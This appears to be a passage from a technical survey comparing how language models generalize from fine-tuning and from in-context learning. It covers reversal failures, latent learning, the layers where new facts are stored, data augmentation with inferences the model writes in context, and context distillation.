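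Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, compared the two methods in pretrained models. The models had to sort pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 into two classes with the meaningless labels "Baz" and "Rud". When the pairs are plotted as points on a square grid, a straight line separates the classes, and the experimenters can set the line to any angle.

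In one experiment, Llama-3-8B received between 1 and 200 examples per class, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, in the same order. A fresh copy of the model was fine-tuned for each number of examples. Both methods were tested on all 10,000 possible pairs. Accuracy was similar for both and rose at a similar rate with more examples, though the fine-tuned model was more confident in its answers.

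Average accuracy hid a difference in how the prompted and fine-tuned models handled the angle of the line. The prompted model did best at 0°, 45° and 90°. At 0° and 90°, only one of the two numbers matters, and at 45° the task is to decide which number is larger, a comparison that appears often in pretraining. The experimenters fitted a straight line to the model's answers to estimate the boundary it had learned. The fitted angle was too large when the true angle was 30° and too small when it was 60°, so the model was biased toward the familiar comparison at 45°. The fine-tuned model also did better at those three angles, but it was less biased toward 45°.

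When the examples strictly alternated between the two classes, the prompted model gave each subsequent pair the label that was due next, even if the prompt had explicitly assigned that pair to the other class. Patterns with a longer period had little or no effect. An experimenter who balances the classes by alternating them may therefore end up measuring pattern completion.

Confavreux and colleagues also recorded the model's internal activity at the last token before the answer, and measured how similar it was for different pairs of numbers. Activity in the early layers looked alike under both methods. From the middle layers on, the fine-tuned model's activity collapsed into two opposite directions, one for each label, and lost much of the detail about individual pairs. The prompted model kept that detail through all its layers.

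LoRA weakened the collapse, but the overall pattern still resembled full fine-tuning much more than prompting. The collapse also appeared in Qwen3-8B. It persisted when the researchers froze the matrix that turns internal activity into output tokens, and it deepened with further training after accuracy leveled off.

Confavreux and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning generalizes less well because it discards information about the input. Their evidence is only correlational, and on their own task this loss did not lower accuracy. They predict that it will make a fine-tuned model worse at learning something else. A direct test would be to fine-tune a model on one boundary and count how many extra examples it then needs to learn a different one.

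### What a text implies but training does not ask

Neither explanation does much to explain reversals, where the fine-tuned model has learned the fact but still cannot answer the reversed question. *Latent learning* argues that such failures occur because training stores information in a form suited to the current task, but not to other tasks that the same text would support.

Suppose a model trains on sequences of the form [x, t, f(x, t)], where x is the input text, t is a cue that specifies the task, and f(x, t) is the correct output. Suppose it has also learned a second task t′ from other examples. The claim is that if the model trains on x only with the cue t, it will generally be unable to perform t′ on x later when x is absent, even though it could do so with x in the prompt.

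In the paper's example, x is "Plato taught Aristotle", t is "Who did Plato teach?" and t′ is "Who taught Aristotle?" The theory predicts these results:

| Text in the prompt | Question | Predicted answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plato taught Aristotle | Who did Plato teach? | Right |
| None | Who did Plato teach? | Right |
| Plato taught Aristotle | Who taught Aristotle? | Right |
| None | Who taught Aristotle? | Usually wrong |

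An experimenter should run all four tests. If the model fails the second, it never learned the fact. If it fails the third, it cannot make the inference at all. A failure on the fourth supports the theory only if the model passes the other three.

The researchers trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on several tasks of this kind. One used 4,096 codebooks, each of which replaces 40 input symbols with symbols from a larger set. The training data contained the full definition of every codebook and exercises in using it. For some codebooks, the exercises left out certain symbols. The model could recite the definitions of those symbols, and it could encode them when the prompt included the definition, but it almost always failed when the prompt didn't.

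In another task, the training data contained 20,000 facts about invented things and the reverse of all but 200 of them. The model still failed on the 200 missing reversals. Lack of practice at reversing can't explain this failure, because 99% of the facts appeared in both directions.

The researchers then gave a model access to its own training documents. During both training and testing, they put a document with the relevant information in the prompt, usually among several irrelevant ones. The model did very well on the codebook symbols and reversals it had previously failed on. Neither training with much larger batches nor retrieving only irrelevant documents had this effect, so the model needed the original text itself.

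Retrieval worked well only when the training data also contained examples whose answer depended on something earlier in the same example. In the reversal task, an eighth of the training sequences stated a fact and its reverse together. Without these sequences, the model with retrieval scored about 12% on the held-out reversals. In the codebook task, the corresponding examples gave a definition followed by an exercise that used it, and without them the score was about 6%. Retrieved text is of little use to a model that has not learned to draw inferences from its context. Large language models get plenty of practice at this in pretraining, but a small model trained from scratch on isolated facts may not.

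The theory also applies to tasks without language. In one experiment, an agent learned to find 15 of the 20 objects in each of a set of mazes. It often passed the other five but was never asked to find them during training. When later asked to find one of those five, it did much worse than on the trained objects. Retrieving records of earlier trips helped significantly, though its performance was still far from perfect.

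In these experiments, the researchers chose the relevant document themselves, but a real system would have to find it, which is hard. A model that reasons in writing can partly do this by recalling a fact and writing it down. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, researchers used reinforcement learning to train Gemini 2.5 Flash to recall facts this way, and on syllogisms it did almost as well as a model with the whole dataset in its prompt. It remained well behind on reversals that could not be answered by chaining other facts together, which fits the theory.

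The successes of fine-tuning are harder to explain. A model that learned about Latent AI and the Pangolin chatbot from separate documents could sometimes reply in German, although no document had asked it to. *Latent learning* points out that success in such studies is usually low and may come from association. Its own results on the hierarchy of invented categories support the association explanation. The model without retrieval did fairly well on held-out questions when related facts hinted at the answer, and worse when the wrong options shared those hints. The theory only requires the new task to be "sufficiently different" from the trained one, without specifying how different, so for now it explains failures better than it predicts them.

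### Where a new fact sits in the layers

A model can also store a fact in a form it cannot use to answer even a direct question. In an earlier part of his *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu pretrained models on invented biographies until they could reproduce the facts with over 99% accuracy. He then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people. The models could answer almost no questions correctly about the other half, unless the pretraining data had presented the facts in varied forms.

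Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, looked for the parts of a model that make stored facts usable. Suppose that a model learns from fine-tuning that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and has to say what language people in his city speak. Feng and colleagues divide the work among three groups of components:

- **Upstream** components recognize from the question that it concerns John Doe.
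- **Informative** components hold the new fact and supply Tokyo.
- **Downstream** components turn Tokyo into Japanese.

Fine-tuning mainly has to change the informative components. The other two groups, which Feng and colleagues call extractive structures, must already exist. Because a model's layers run in a fixed order, the theory predicts that a new fact used in the first step of a two-hop question has to be in the earlier layers, so that later ones can build on it, while a new fact used in the second step has to be in the later layers.

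Feng and colleagues tested this on OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers. One dataset taught it where 20 invented people live and asked for the local language. The other taught it who the mayor of each city is and asked for the mayor of the city with a certain landmark. During fine-tuning, the researchers froze some of the layers. The table shows the average rank of the correct answer among the 20 options, where 0 is best and guessing gives 9.5:

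| Frozen layers | New fact is the first step | New fact is the second step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.3 | 9.5 |

In the first three rows, the model learned the new facts perfectly, so a simple recall test would not have distinguished a model that could use a fact as a first step from one that could not. Ordinary fine-tuning stores the fact in both places, which is useful because nobody knows in advance how later questions will depend on it.

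Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, found a similar division by another method. They fine-tuned four models on facts about which actors appeared together in invented films, then ran hybrids that used the fine-tuned weights for some tokens and the original weights for the rest. The hybrids recovered nearly all the new knowledge when they used the fine-tuned weights only for the first actor's name and the last token before the answer, and almost none when they used them everywhere except those two places. The fine-tuned model thus retrieves a fact partly when it processes the name and partly just before it answers. Nief and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's five most probable next tokens, which is more lenient than requiring the model to generate it.

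The layer account does not fully explain why models fail to combine two new facts. Balesni and colleagues trained the first facts into Llama's lower layers and the second facts into its higher ones, as the account would recommend, and the model still did no better than chance. One possible reason is that Tokyo is a familiar concept that other layers can recognize, while the bridge entity in their test was an invented person. The late layers may have learned to respond to that person's name in the text, but not to what the early layers produce when they retrieve the person. No experiment has tested this directly.

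### How a model learns to use stored facts

Feng and colleagues think that extractive structures form in pretraining when a model is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. If the model has learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo, it can predict a sentence about his speaking Japanese by retrieving Tokyo and mapping it to Japanese. If the sentence about Japanese comes first, the model can only memorize it. The order of the training data should therefore affect whether these structures form.

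To test this, they invented a kind of inference that no model could have seen. They assigned an animal to each city, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained OLMo on both kinds of statement for 80 people, then taught it only the "dax" statements for 20 others and checked whether it could infer their animals. It did significantly worse if all the "wug" statements had come before the "dax" ones. All versions of the model had learned the training statements equally well.

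A second experiment moved the new ability from one copy of the model to another. The researchers trained a copy on "dax" statements with the cities reassigned, then added the first model's weight changes from learning the "wug" statements. The average rank of the correct animal under the new city assignments improved from 9.1 to 1.1. Adding the changes from a model trained only on "wug" statements improved it only to 8.4. The first model's weight changes therefore contained a way of converting cities into animals, not just a list of people and their animals.

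The effects were weaker in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and they depended heavily on the learning rate. OLMo learned the facts at two learning rates but was much better at drawing the inferences at the lower one. Feng and colleagues can't explain why it also made a few correct inferences after training in the unfavorable order.

How a model stores its existing knowledge also affects how well it generalizes from fine-tuning. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) assigned each continent an arbitrary animal and fine-tuned models to name the animal for some places, without mentioning continents. A model that learns "crab" for Paris should answer "crab" for Munich if it can use its knowledge that both cities are in Europe. They built 70 such tests from different relations and ran them on eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

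Before fine-tuning, they measured how well a simple linear classifier could read the original answer, such as the continent, from the model's internal activity at the place name. Within each model, this measure correlated with later generalization at 0.87 to 0.92 and predicted it better than the model's accuracy at recalling the original fact did. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for that accuracy, the size of the relation and how often the names occur in pretraining text.

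The errors fit the same account. When a fine-tuned model gave Munich the wrong animal, that animal's continent was more often among the linear classifier's top guesses than among the model's own. This doesn't prove that linear structure causes generalization, and Mehri and Schütze did not compare fine-tuning with prompting. But a developer can make the measurement with little compute before starting a training run. It may also help explain why Llama could combine new facts with some kinds of old facts much better than with others.

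### Is in-context learning a form of gradient descent?

One line of theory suggests that the two methods should generalize alike, because a transformer reading examples in its prompt may carry out gradient descent internally. The idea is easiest to see with a linear model, which predicts W x for an input x. One gradient step on N examples with inputs xᵢ and answers yᵢ changes its prediction to

W x + (η/N) Σ (yᵢ − W xᵢ)(xᵢ · x)

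Each example contributes its current error multiplied by its similarity to the new input, xᵢ · x. A transformer's attention layers similarly add up information from earlier tokens, weighting each according to how well it matches the current one.

For example, suppose W starts at zero and the learning rate is 1. The example inputs are (1, 0), with answer 4, and (0, 1), with answer 2. One gradient step changes W to (2, 1), which predicts 3 for the input (1, 1). An attention layer without the usual softmax scaling can also predict 3, without changing any weights. Both examples have a similarity of 1 to the new input, so the layer adds 4 and 2 and divides by the number of examples.

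According to *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023), experiments suggest that transformers learn to implement gradient descent when they train on random linear problems of this kind. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends this idea and proposes that transformers with softmax attention may classify examples in context by a related method.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two claims. The weaker claim is that some set of transformer weights makes in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent on a given task. The stronger claim is that this equivalence holds for any pretrained language model and any well-defined task. If the stronger claim were true, a model with examples in its prompt would generalize exactly as a copy fine-tuned on them does. The large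 gap between the two methods on reversed facts counts against the stronger claim.

Shen and colleagues add more direct evidence. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages the loss over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but order does matter in a prompt. Reordering eight example news stories changed LLaMA-7B's predictions more when the stories were in the prompt than when the researchers fine-tuned the model on them, even with training methods that are somewhat sensitive to order. The mathematical construction behind the modest claim also requires some weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, and LLaMA's contain far fewer.

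They then compared prompting with fine-tuning on four classification datasets, giving both methods the same one to eight examples. Prompting was usually more accurate. Fine-tuning on eight news stories gave 42% accuracy, and it took 512 stories to reach 69%. The ten most probable next tokens overlapped less between a prompted model and a fine-tuned one than between two models prompted with the examples in different orders.

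The overlap result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Shen and colleagues also found little overlap among fine-tuned models from different learning rates and stages of training. Low overlap is therefore often found even when both models were trained by gradient descent. The difference in sensitivity to order is better evidence because it follows from how the two methods work.

The modest claim could still be true of some part of a pretrained model. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned only the attention weights that the theory points to, in one middle or one deep layer, and found a similar gap, but they could not search every subset of the weights. Even if a language model runs gradient descent on some small internal model while it reads a prompt, fine-tuning changes a different and much larger set of weights, so a developer would have no reason to expect in-context learning and fine-tuning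 to generalize the same way.

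## Adding inferences made in context to the training data

A model that can't draw an inference from its weights can often draw it from a prompt. A developer can therefore have the model write out its inferences while the documents are in context, and then fine-tune it on what it wrote. This kind of augmentation has five steps:

1. Put one or more documents in the model's prompt.
2. Ask the model to write what follows from them.
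3. Check the output and discard whatever does not follow.
4. Add the rest to the original documents.
5. Fine-tune on the combined data.

Given the sentence "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model might write "glon are less dangerous than femp". Fine-tuning on the new sentence trains the model to complete a sentence that begins with "glon", which the original sentence did not. If one document states that gruds are abmes and a linked document states that abmes are rony, the model can write "gruds are rony" when both are in its prompt. After fine-tuning on that sentence, it only has to recall one fact instead of combining two.

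### Local and global prompts

Lampinen and colleagues generated their extra data with two prompts. In the local prompt, they gave the model one sentence and asked for rephrasings and new statements that follow from it. They told it to rely only on logic and language, whether or not the things named exist, and gave examples such as turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". In the global prompt, they gave the model the whole training set followed by one target document, and asked it to state all the consequences of that document as explicitly as possible. Only the global prompt lets the model connect the two documents about gruds.

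Fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on the augmented data removed most of the failures described in earlier sections. On the fictional celebrities, accuracy on reversed questions rose from near zero to about that of in-context learning. Augmented fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on the nonsense comparisons and the simple syllogisms. On the hierarchy of invented categories, it improved even the answers to rephrased training facts and often beat in-context learning. The held-out categories, for which the training data give only the parent category, remained very difficult. The global prompt generally worked slightly better than the other prompt on the hierarchy.

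Training on inferences made in context can beat in-context learning itself, but the prompted model had disadvantages in this comparison. It had to score each answer immediately, whereas the model had space to write when it generated the inferences. The prompted model also had only an eighth of the hierarchy's documents, while the fine-tuned one trained on all of them. Lampinen and colleagues add that fine-tuning may have made the nonsense words more familiar. A prompted model that had all the documents and could reason in writing might well catch up. Augmentation has a clearer advantage with the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, which made poor use of long prompts but still improved with augmented training.

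### Splitting documents into sentences

The benefit also depends on how the developer splits the text into training examples. Lampinen and colleagues tried two ways of splitting a document of n sentences. Independent splitting makes each sentence its own example. Cumulative splitting also makes n examples, but each contains a sentence and all those before it.

On the hierarchy, splitting consistently helped when the data were augmented. Without augmentation, it sometimes made the results worse. (The caption of the relevant plot states the opposite, but the researchers left the documents whole in their main unaugmented runs because splitting had hurt them.)

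The researchers suggest that the model learns less from an augmented document because some parts of it make others easy to predict. Suppose the document contains "gruds are a type of abmes" and then "abmes include gruds". After reading the first sentence, the model might give the last word of the second a probability of 0.9. The gradient step raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so here the factor is only 0.1. If the second sentence stands alone and the model gives its last word a probability of 0.01, the factor is 0.99, which makes the push about ten times as strong.

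Ordinary documents are less repetitive, so splitting them has less benefit. Splitting may also remove useful context, since neighboring sentences about the same category can help the model associate that category with its properties.

### News items and self-written questions

In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) tested augmentation on 75 invented news items, 15 each on mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and events. Each item has five multiple-choice questions about its consequences. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and one of its questions asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. The researchers used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and let the models reason in writing before answering.

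Models with 3 billion parameters or more answered well when the news was in the prompt, but did poorly after fine-tuning on it. The two smallest models struggled even with the news in the prompt. Park and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run, chosen by its score on the test questions, which favored fine-tuning. By the end of training, the accuracy of the plainly fine-tuned models had almost always dropped to zero. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so these models had probably stopped producing valid answers. Part of the measured gap therefore probably arose because fine-tuning damaged the models' ability to follow the answer format, not because they failed to learn the news.

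They then compared three kinds of augmentation, with 1,024 training conversations per news item in each:

- **Paraphrase.** The model restates the news in different words.
- **Implication.** The model writes a paragraph about what the news implies.
- **Self-QA.** The model writes questions about the news. In a separate conversation, with the news in the prompt, it reasons through each question and answers it as if it had known the news all along.

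Self-QA did best. In the larger models, it came close to in-context learning on mathematics and coding, but a gap remained in the other three subjects. Paraphrasing barely helped the 14-billion-parameter model.

One likely reason is that self-written answers apply the news, while paraphrases only repeat it. The implications were often too vague to help. For an item defining a "sumgit transform", a 7-billion-parameter model wrote about possible uses in algorithm analysis and signal processing but calculated no values. Self-QA also trains the model in nearly the same format as the test, with a question followed by reasoning and an answer. Because each item has so many generated questions, some may match test questions, especially in arithmetic with small numbers.

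### Contextual shadowing

Park and colleagues also tried putting the news at the start of each training conversation, before the self-written question and answer. Although the news was correct and relevant, the models then learned almost nothing from the questions and answers. The same happened when paraphrases or implications replaced them, and in models of every size.

The researchers call this contextual shadowing, and their explanation closely resembles the one for sentence splitting. When the definition of addiplication is in the context, the model can use it to work out that the answer is 28. The model then predicts the answer well, so the loss is low and the gradient hardly changes the weights. Without the definition, the model can only lower its loss by storing something about addiplication in its weights.

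A developer should therefore keep the source document in the prompt while generating the inferences and remove it from the training examples. This is harder with textbooks and contracts, which define a term and then use it for many pages. *KItCAT* (2026) takes a different approach and corrupts the text that the model reads during training. The paper describes this as complementary to rephrasing and other augmentation. Corruption may help partly because a corrupted context reveals less about the text that follows.

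Training a model on the news can also make it worse at answering questions with the news in its prompt. This happened at some point in most of Park and colleagues' runs, even as the model got better at answering without the news. Longer training often reversed the decline.

### Discarding statements that conflict

These methods do little to check what the model writes. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) makes checking central. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. The model generates implications and contradictions of a seed statement, then estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The procedure then picks the most probable logically consistent combination.

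For example, suppose the model gives a seed statement a 0.6 probability of being true, an implication of it 0.3 and a contradiction of it 0.8. If the seed is true, the implication must be true and the contradiction false, which scores 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036. If the seed is false, the implication can be false and the contradiction true, which are their more likely values, and the score is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224. The procedure therefore rejects the seed, even though the model gave it a 0.6 probability of being true. When the seed comes from a trusted document, the developer fixes it as true, and the check discards only generated statements that conflict with it.

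The consistency check helped when Llama-2-7B wrote its own seeds. On a test of true and false claims, the model scored 71.7% with prompting alone, 77.5% after training without the check and 83.5% after training with it. The two scores after training each have an uncertainty of about 3 points.

Akyürek and colleagues also used the method on facts about celebrities' parents, with a general prompt for implications that was not written for reversals. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from 2.2% to 48.3%. It rose only from 3.7% to 10.7% on invented descriptions whose training text put the name first. Lampinen and colleagues included reversals among the examples in their prompt, which probably explains much of why their result on similar data was so much better.

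### Writing about every pair of entities

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) introduces EntiGraph, a method meant to produce more varied text than rephrasing does. A model lists the entities in a document, which are its people, places and concepts. It then writes a text about how the entities in each pair and each group of three are related in that document. A document with 20 entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so even a short source yields a lot of different text.

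EntiGraph used GPT-4 Turbo to generate 455 million tokens of text from 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. Training Llama 3 8B on the generated text raised its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the sources from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original sources made the model slightly worse, and training on rephrased versions improved it much more slowly. Llama 3 8B without this additional training scored 60.4% when relevant passages were retrieved into its prompt. Training on EntiGraph's text therefore gave about 80% of the improvement that retrieval did, with no documents in the prompt.

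GPT-4 scored 51.3% on the same questions without the books, so the smaller model can't have learned everything from GPT-4's prior knowledge. But the experiment doesn't show that a model could do this well by writing its own training data.

### Rewarding text that teaches well

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write better training data for itself. Their method, SEAL, has the model write several sets of implications for a passage. For each set, SEAL fine-tunes a copy of the model with LoRA and tests the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. It then trains the model to write more text like the set that scored best.

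The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B and Wikipedia passages from SQuAD. They either trained on one passage at a time or on 200 together:

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| With the model's own implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| With implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| With implications written after SEAL training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

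The reward raised accuracy by 7.3 points for single passages, but by only 2.8 points for 200 passages together. Some of the benefit came from longer, more detailed implications, and Zweiger and colleagues found that simply asking for longer ones also helped.

The reward is also slow to compute. Testing each candidate takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires a separate fine-tuning run. Two rounds with 50 passages and five candidates per passage would take four to six hours if run sequentially. The method also needs reference questions for every training passage, which a company with a new manual is unlikely to have. When the model learned one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined.

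### Simpler prompts and more text

*SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on whether the more elaborate methods are worth the trouble. It uses seven fixed prompts to generate training text, including key concepts, case studies, implications and a teacher's explanation. With equal numbers of training tokens, this method matched or beat both EntiGraph and SEAL once the amount of generated text was large. On the 200 SQuAD passages, increasing the number of generated texts per passage from 5 to 27 raised accuracy from 58.2% to 70.7%. Tang and colleagues also found that generators trained by reinforcement learning did well with small amounts of text, but their output became repetitive as the amount grew.

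In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) went further than SEAL by letting Qwen3-8B design its own prompts for generating data. Accuracy peaked at 45.1% with these prompts, compared with 50.3% with a simple human-written prompt requesting several rewrites of the passage. The model's prompts also quickly became similar to one another.

Mixing kinds of text seems to matter more. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection of books as EntiGraph and scaled several existing methods up to 700 million tokens, but their accuracy all leveled off below that of retrieval. An equal mixture of self-contained documents and questions with explained answers kept improving and eventually reached 67.0% accuracy, a relative lead of 2.6% over retrieval. Training on answers without explanations led to poor accuracy, which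 supports the idea that Self-QA works partly because the model practices reasoning from what it has stored.

### False, missing and expensive inferences

Fine-tuning on a false inference teaches the model a false fact. Yang and colleagues checked part of EntiGraph's output by hand and found no errors, but they warn that there could be more errors when the source is a complex research paper. In *New News*, a 3-billion-parameter model was given the news that a virus makes raw chicken safe to eat. It then wrote that some countries do not permit raw chicken and that the virus might upset the balance of microbes in soil and water, neither of which the news supports. A consistency check might miss such additions because they don't contradict the source, and the model that runs the check may be the same one that wrote them.

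A second weakness is that the training data contain only the inferences that the prompt happens to elicit. Akyürek and colleagues' tests with changed facts show how much this matters. If the training text states that Rishi Sunak has become prime minister, a question about the prime minister's wife also requires knowing whom Sunak married. The researchers therefore tried a prompt that first has the model recall related facts and then combine them with the new one:

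| Training data | 10 changed facts | 1,000 changed facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The changed facts alone | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| With direct implications | 20.0% | 8.1% |
| With implications that use related facts | 41.7% | 12.3% |

Recalling related facts doubled accuracy when there were 10 changes. With 1,000 changes, even the better prompt left most questions unanswered. Nobody can list in advance every fact a customer might combine with a new price list.

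The global prompt includes the whole collection each time the model processes one document, so doubling the number of documents roughly quadruples the total text processed. Lampinen and colleagues' 2,200 documents form about 2.4 million pairs, and a longer chain of facts can involve any number of documents.

The generated text is also far longer than the source. Yang and colleagues used EntiGraph to expand their books 350-fold, and Tang and colleagues went up to 4,000-fold for SQuAD. Han and colleagues estimate that a 14-billion-parameter model needs 102 times the source tokens to match retrieval, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model needs 813 times. Expanding a 50,000-token manual 350-fold and training on the result twice, as Yang and colleagues did, would take 35 million training tokens. At the training price used for Qwen3.8-27B in the break-even calculation above, that would cost about $144.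 The company's model would have to answer about 20,600 questions before this became cheaper than reading the manual from a cache, not counting the cost of generating the text.

Some methods need less generated data than others. *DKL* (2026) reports that cutting its generated questions to an eighth lowered performance by only 2.24%, while a competing method's performance depended much more on the amount of data.

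### Learning to infer or learning the answers

If the generated data include "glon are less dangerous than femp", a model that later prefers this sentence may only be recalling it. Recall could explain most of the gains in this section. Lampinen and colleagues describe augmentation as making information hidden in the data more accessible, which does not require the fine-tuned model to get better at inference.

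Yang and colleagues model EntiGraph as pure memorization. In their model, knowledge is a table of pairs of entities, and training fills in only the pairs that the text states. Each generated text may add pairs connected by a chain of facts in the source. Accuracy rises quickly at first, then more slowly, and levels off when the table contains everything that follows from the source. This curve closely fits EntiGraph's measured accuracy, but that is only modest evidence for memorization, because the curve has adjustable parameters and many learning processes slow down in the same way. The trained model could also compare two articles that no generated text had discussed together, though the researchers give this only as an example.

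Han and colleagues' results suggest that models also learn something general about how to recall and use stored facts. They trained a model on generated documents about the books, combined with questions and explained answers about unrelated medical records. Accuracy on the books improved faster than with the documents alone, even though the medical questions contained no answers about the books. Questions about the books themselves worked better still, which suggests that the model gained from both the practice in answering questions and the answers themselves.

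A model that has practiced recall may still not have learned to infer. In the *Latent learning* experiments, small transformers trained on both directions of 99% of the facts could not reverse the rest. A developer can test for the same problem by generating inferences for a random half of the documents, training on these inferences and all the original documents, and asking the same kinds of question about both halves. The developer should also search the generated text for the test answers, since a global prompt can carry facts from one half into the other. If accuracy rises only for the half with added inferences, the model has learned the added answers, and every new document will need its own augmentation.

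## Distilling a prompted model into its own weights

In context distillation, a teacher model reads a prompt, such as a price list or a set of instructions, followed by a question. The student, usually a copy of the same model, sees only the question and learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible token at each position. This gives the student more information than training on the teacher's written inferences, which show only the tokens the teacher happened to pick.

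### Matching the teacher token by token

Let c be the prompt, x the question, y the answer and y_<t the part of the answer before position t. T gives the teacher's probabilities and S the student's, with θ for the student's weights. In the older, off-policy form, the teacher writes the answers and the loss is the forward KL divergence, added up over positions:

L_forward(θ) = average over y from T of Σ KL( T(· | c, x, y_<t) ‖ S(· | x, y_<t; θ) )

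In the on-policy form, the student writes the answers, and the loss is usually the reverse KL divergence:

L_reverse(θ) = average over y from S of Σ KL( S(· | x, y_<t; θ) ‖ T(· | c, x, y_<t) )

The forward loss trains the student to give probability to everything the teacher might write, while the reverse loss trains it to write only what the teacher gives high probability. The cross-entropy loss used to fine-tune on the teacher's answers equals, on average, the forward KL plus the teacher's entropy. The student can't change the teacher's entropy, so the cross-entropy and forward losses have the same gradient on average. Self-QA, in which a model answers its own questions with the news in its prompt, is therefore a noisier form of context distillation, because it trains the student on one sampled answer instead of all the teacher's probabilities.

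It also matters whether the teacher or the student writes the training answers. Suppose the price list gives $40 for a kettle, and the student tends to write "The kettle costs $35". The teacher's answers rarely contain this mistake, so training on them (off-policy) corrects it only indirectly. In on-policy training, the student writes the wrong price, the teacher gives it a low probability, and the gradient step makes the student less likely to repeat it. Developers can combine on-policy answers with either direction of KL. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) derives its method from reverse KL but reports that forward KL worked best in practice.

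The idea goes back to Askell and colleagues' *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) and Snell, Klein and Zhong's *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022). Early versions typically trained off-policy on a fixed prompt, such as a set of guidelines or solved examples.

### On-policy context distillation

In February 2026, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, put the on-policy loss to work on prompts. Each training step goes as follows:

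1. The student answers a batch of questions without the prompt.
2. The teacher processes the prompt, the question and the student's answer, which gives its probabilities at every position of that answer.
3. At each position, the algorithm computes the reverse KL over the student's 256 most probable tokens.
4. It averages the result over the answer and takes a gradient step on the student.

The teacher's weights normally stay frozen. In most of the experiments, teacher and student started as the same model, and training lasted only 50 steps of 128 questions each.

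Some of the prompts contained lessons that a model had written for itself. It solved math problems or played a text game, then wrote general advice based on its attempts, without seeing the correct answers to the math problems. In Frozen Lake the player crosses a small grid without falling into holes, and in Sokoban it pushes a box to a target. The researchers removed some of the rules from the games' instructions, so the model had to work them out. Other prompts were instructions that an earlier method had optimized for medical questions or for detecting hateful text. The table shows a selection of the accuracies:

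| Task and model | No prompt | With prompt | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math, Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% | 80.9% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3% | 31.4% | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 9.4% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 53.9% |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
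| Hateful text, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |

The students did better without the prompt than the original models did with it. Ye and colleagues point out that the students were also trained on questions that the original models had not seen. For math and the games, they saved a checkpoint every two steps and reported the one with the highest test accuracy, an advantage that a prompted model with fixed weights can't have.

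On-policy training beat off-policy training in nearly every comparison, but some margins are small. Each game had 128 test rounds, so the leads amount to four rounds in Frozen Lake and three in Sokoban. The medical results are stronger evidence, since a lead of 5.3 points on 500 questions is about 26 questions.

Lessons written by an 8-billion-parameter model sometimes lowered the accuracy of smaller models when placed in their prompts. The same small models improved after distillation from the larger model with the lessons in its prompt. Distillation also transferred the larger model's skill at math, so the improvement doesn't show that the lessons were easier to learn through training than from a prompt.

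The choice of teacher can determine whether training succeeds. Accuracy on Sokoban was 18.8% when the student's changing weights also served as the teacher, and 53.9% when the teacher was frozen. Shenfeld and colleagues saw similar instability but found a frozen teacher too limiting because it did not improve along with the student, so they used a moving average of the student's recent weights, which changes more slowly than the student.

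### Giving the teacher a worked answer

Ye and colleagues' experiments mostly concern how a model behaves on a task. Shenfeld and colleagues (January 2026) also tested whether a model could learn new facts. They collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters of 2025, which Qwen2.5-7B could not have seen in pretraining, and had GPT-5 write questions and answers about them. During training, the teacher saw both the article and the worked answer to each question. They presented the answer as an example and prompted the teacher to write its own response, which discouraged copying.

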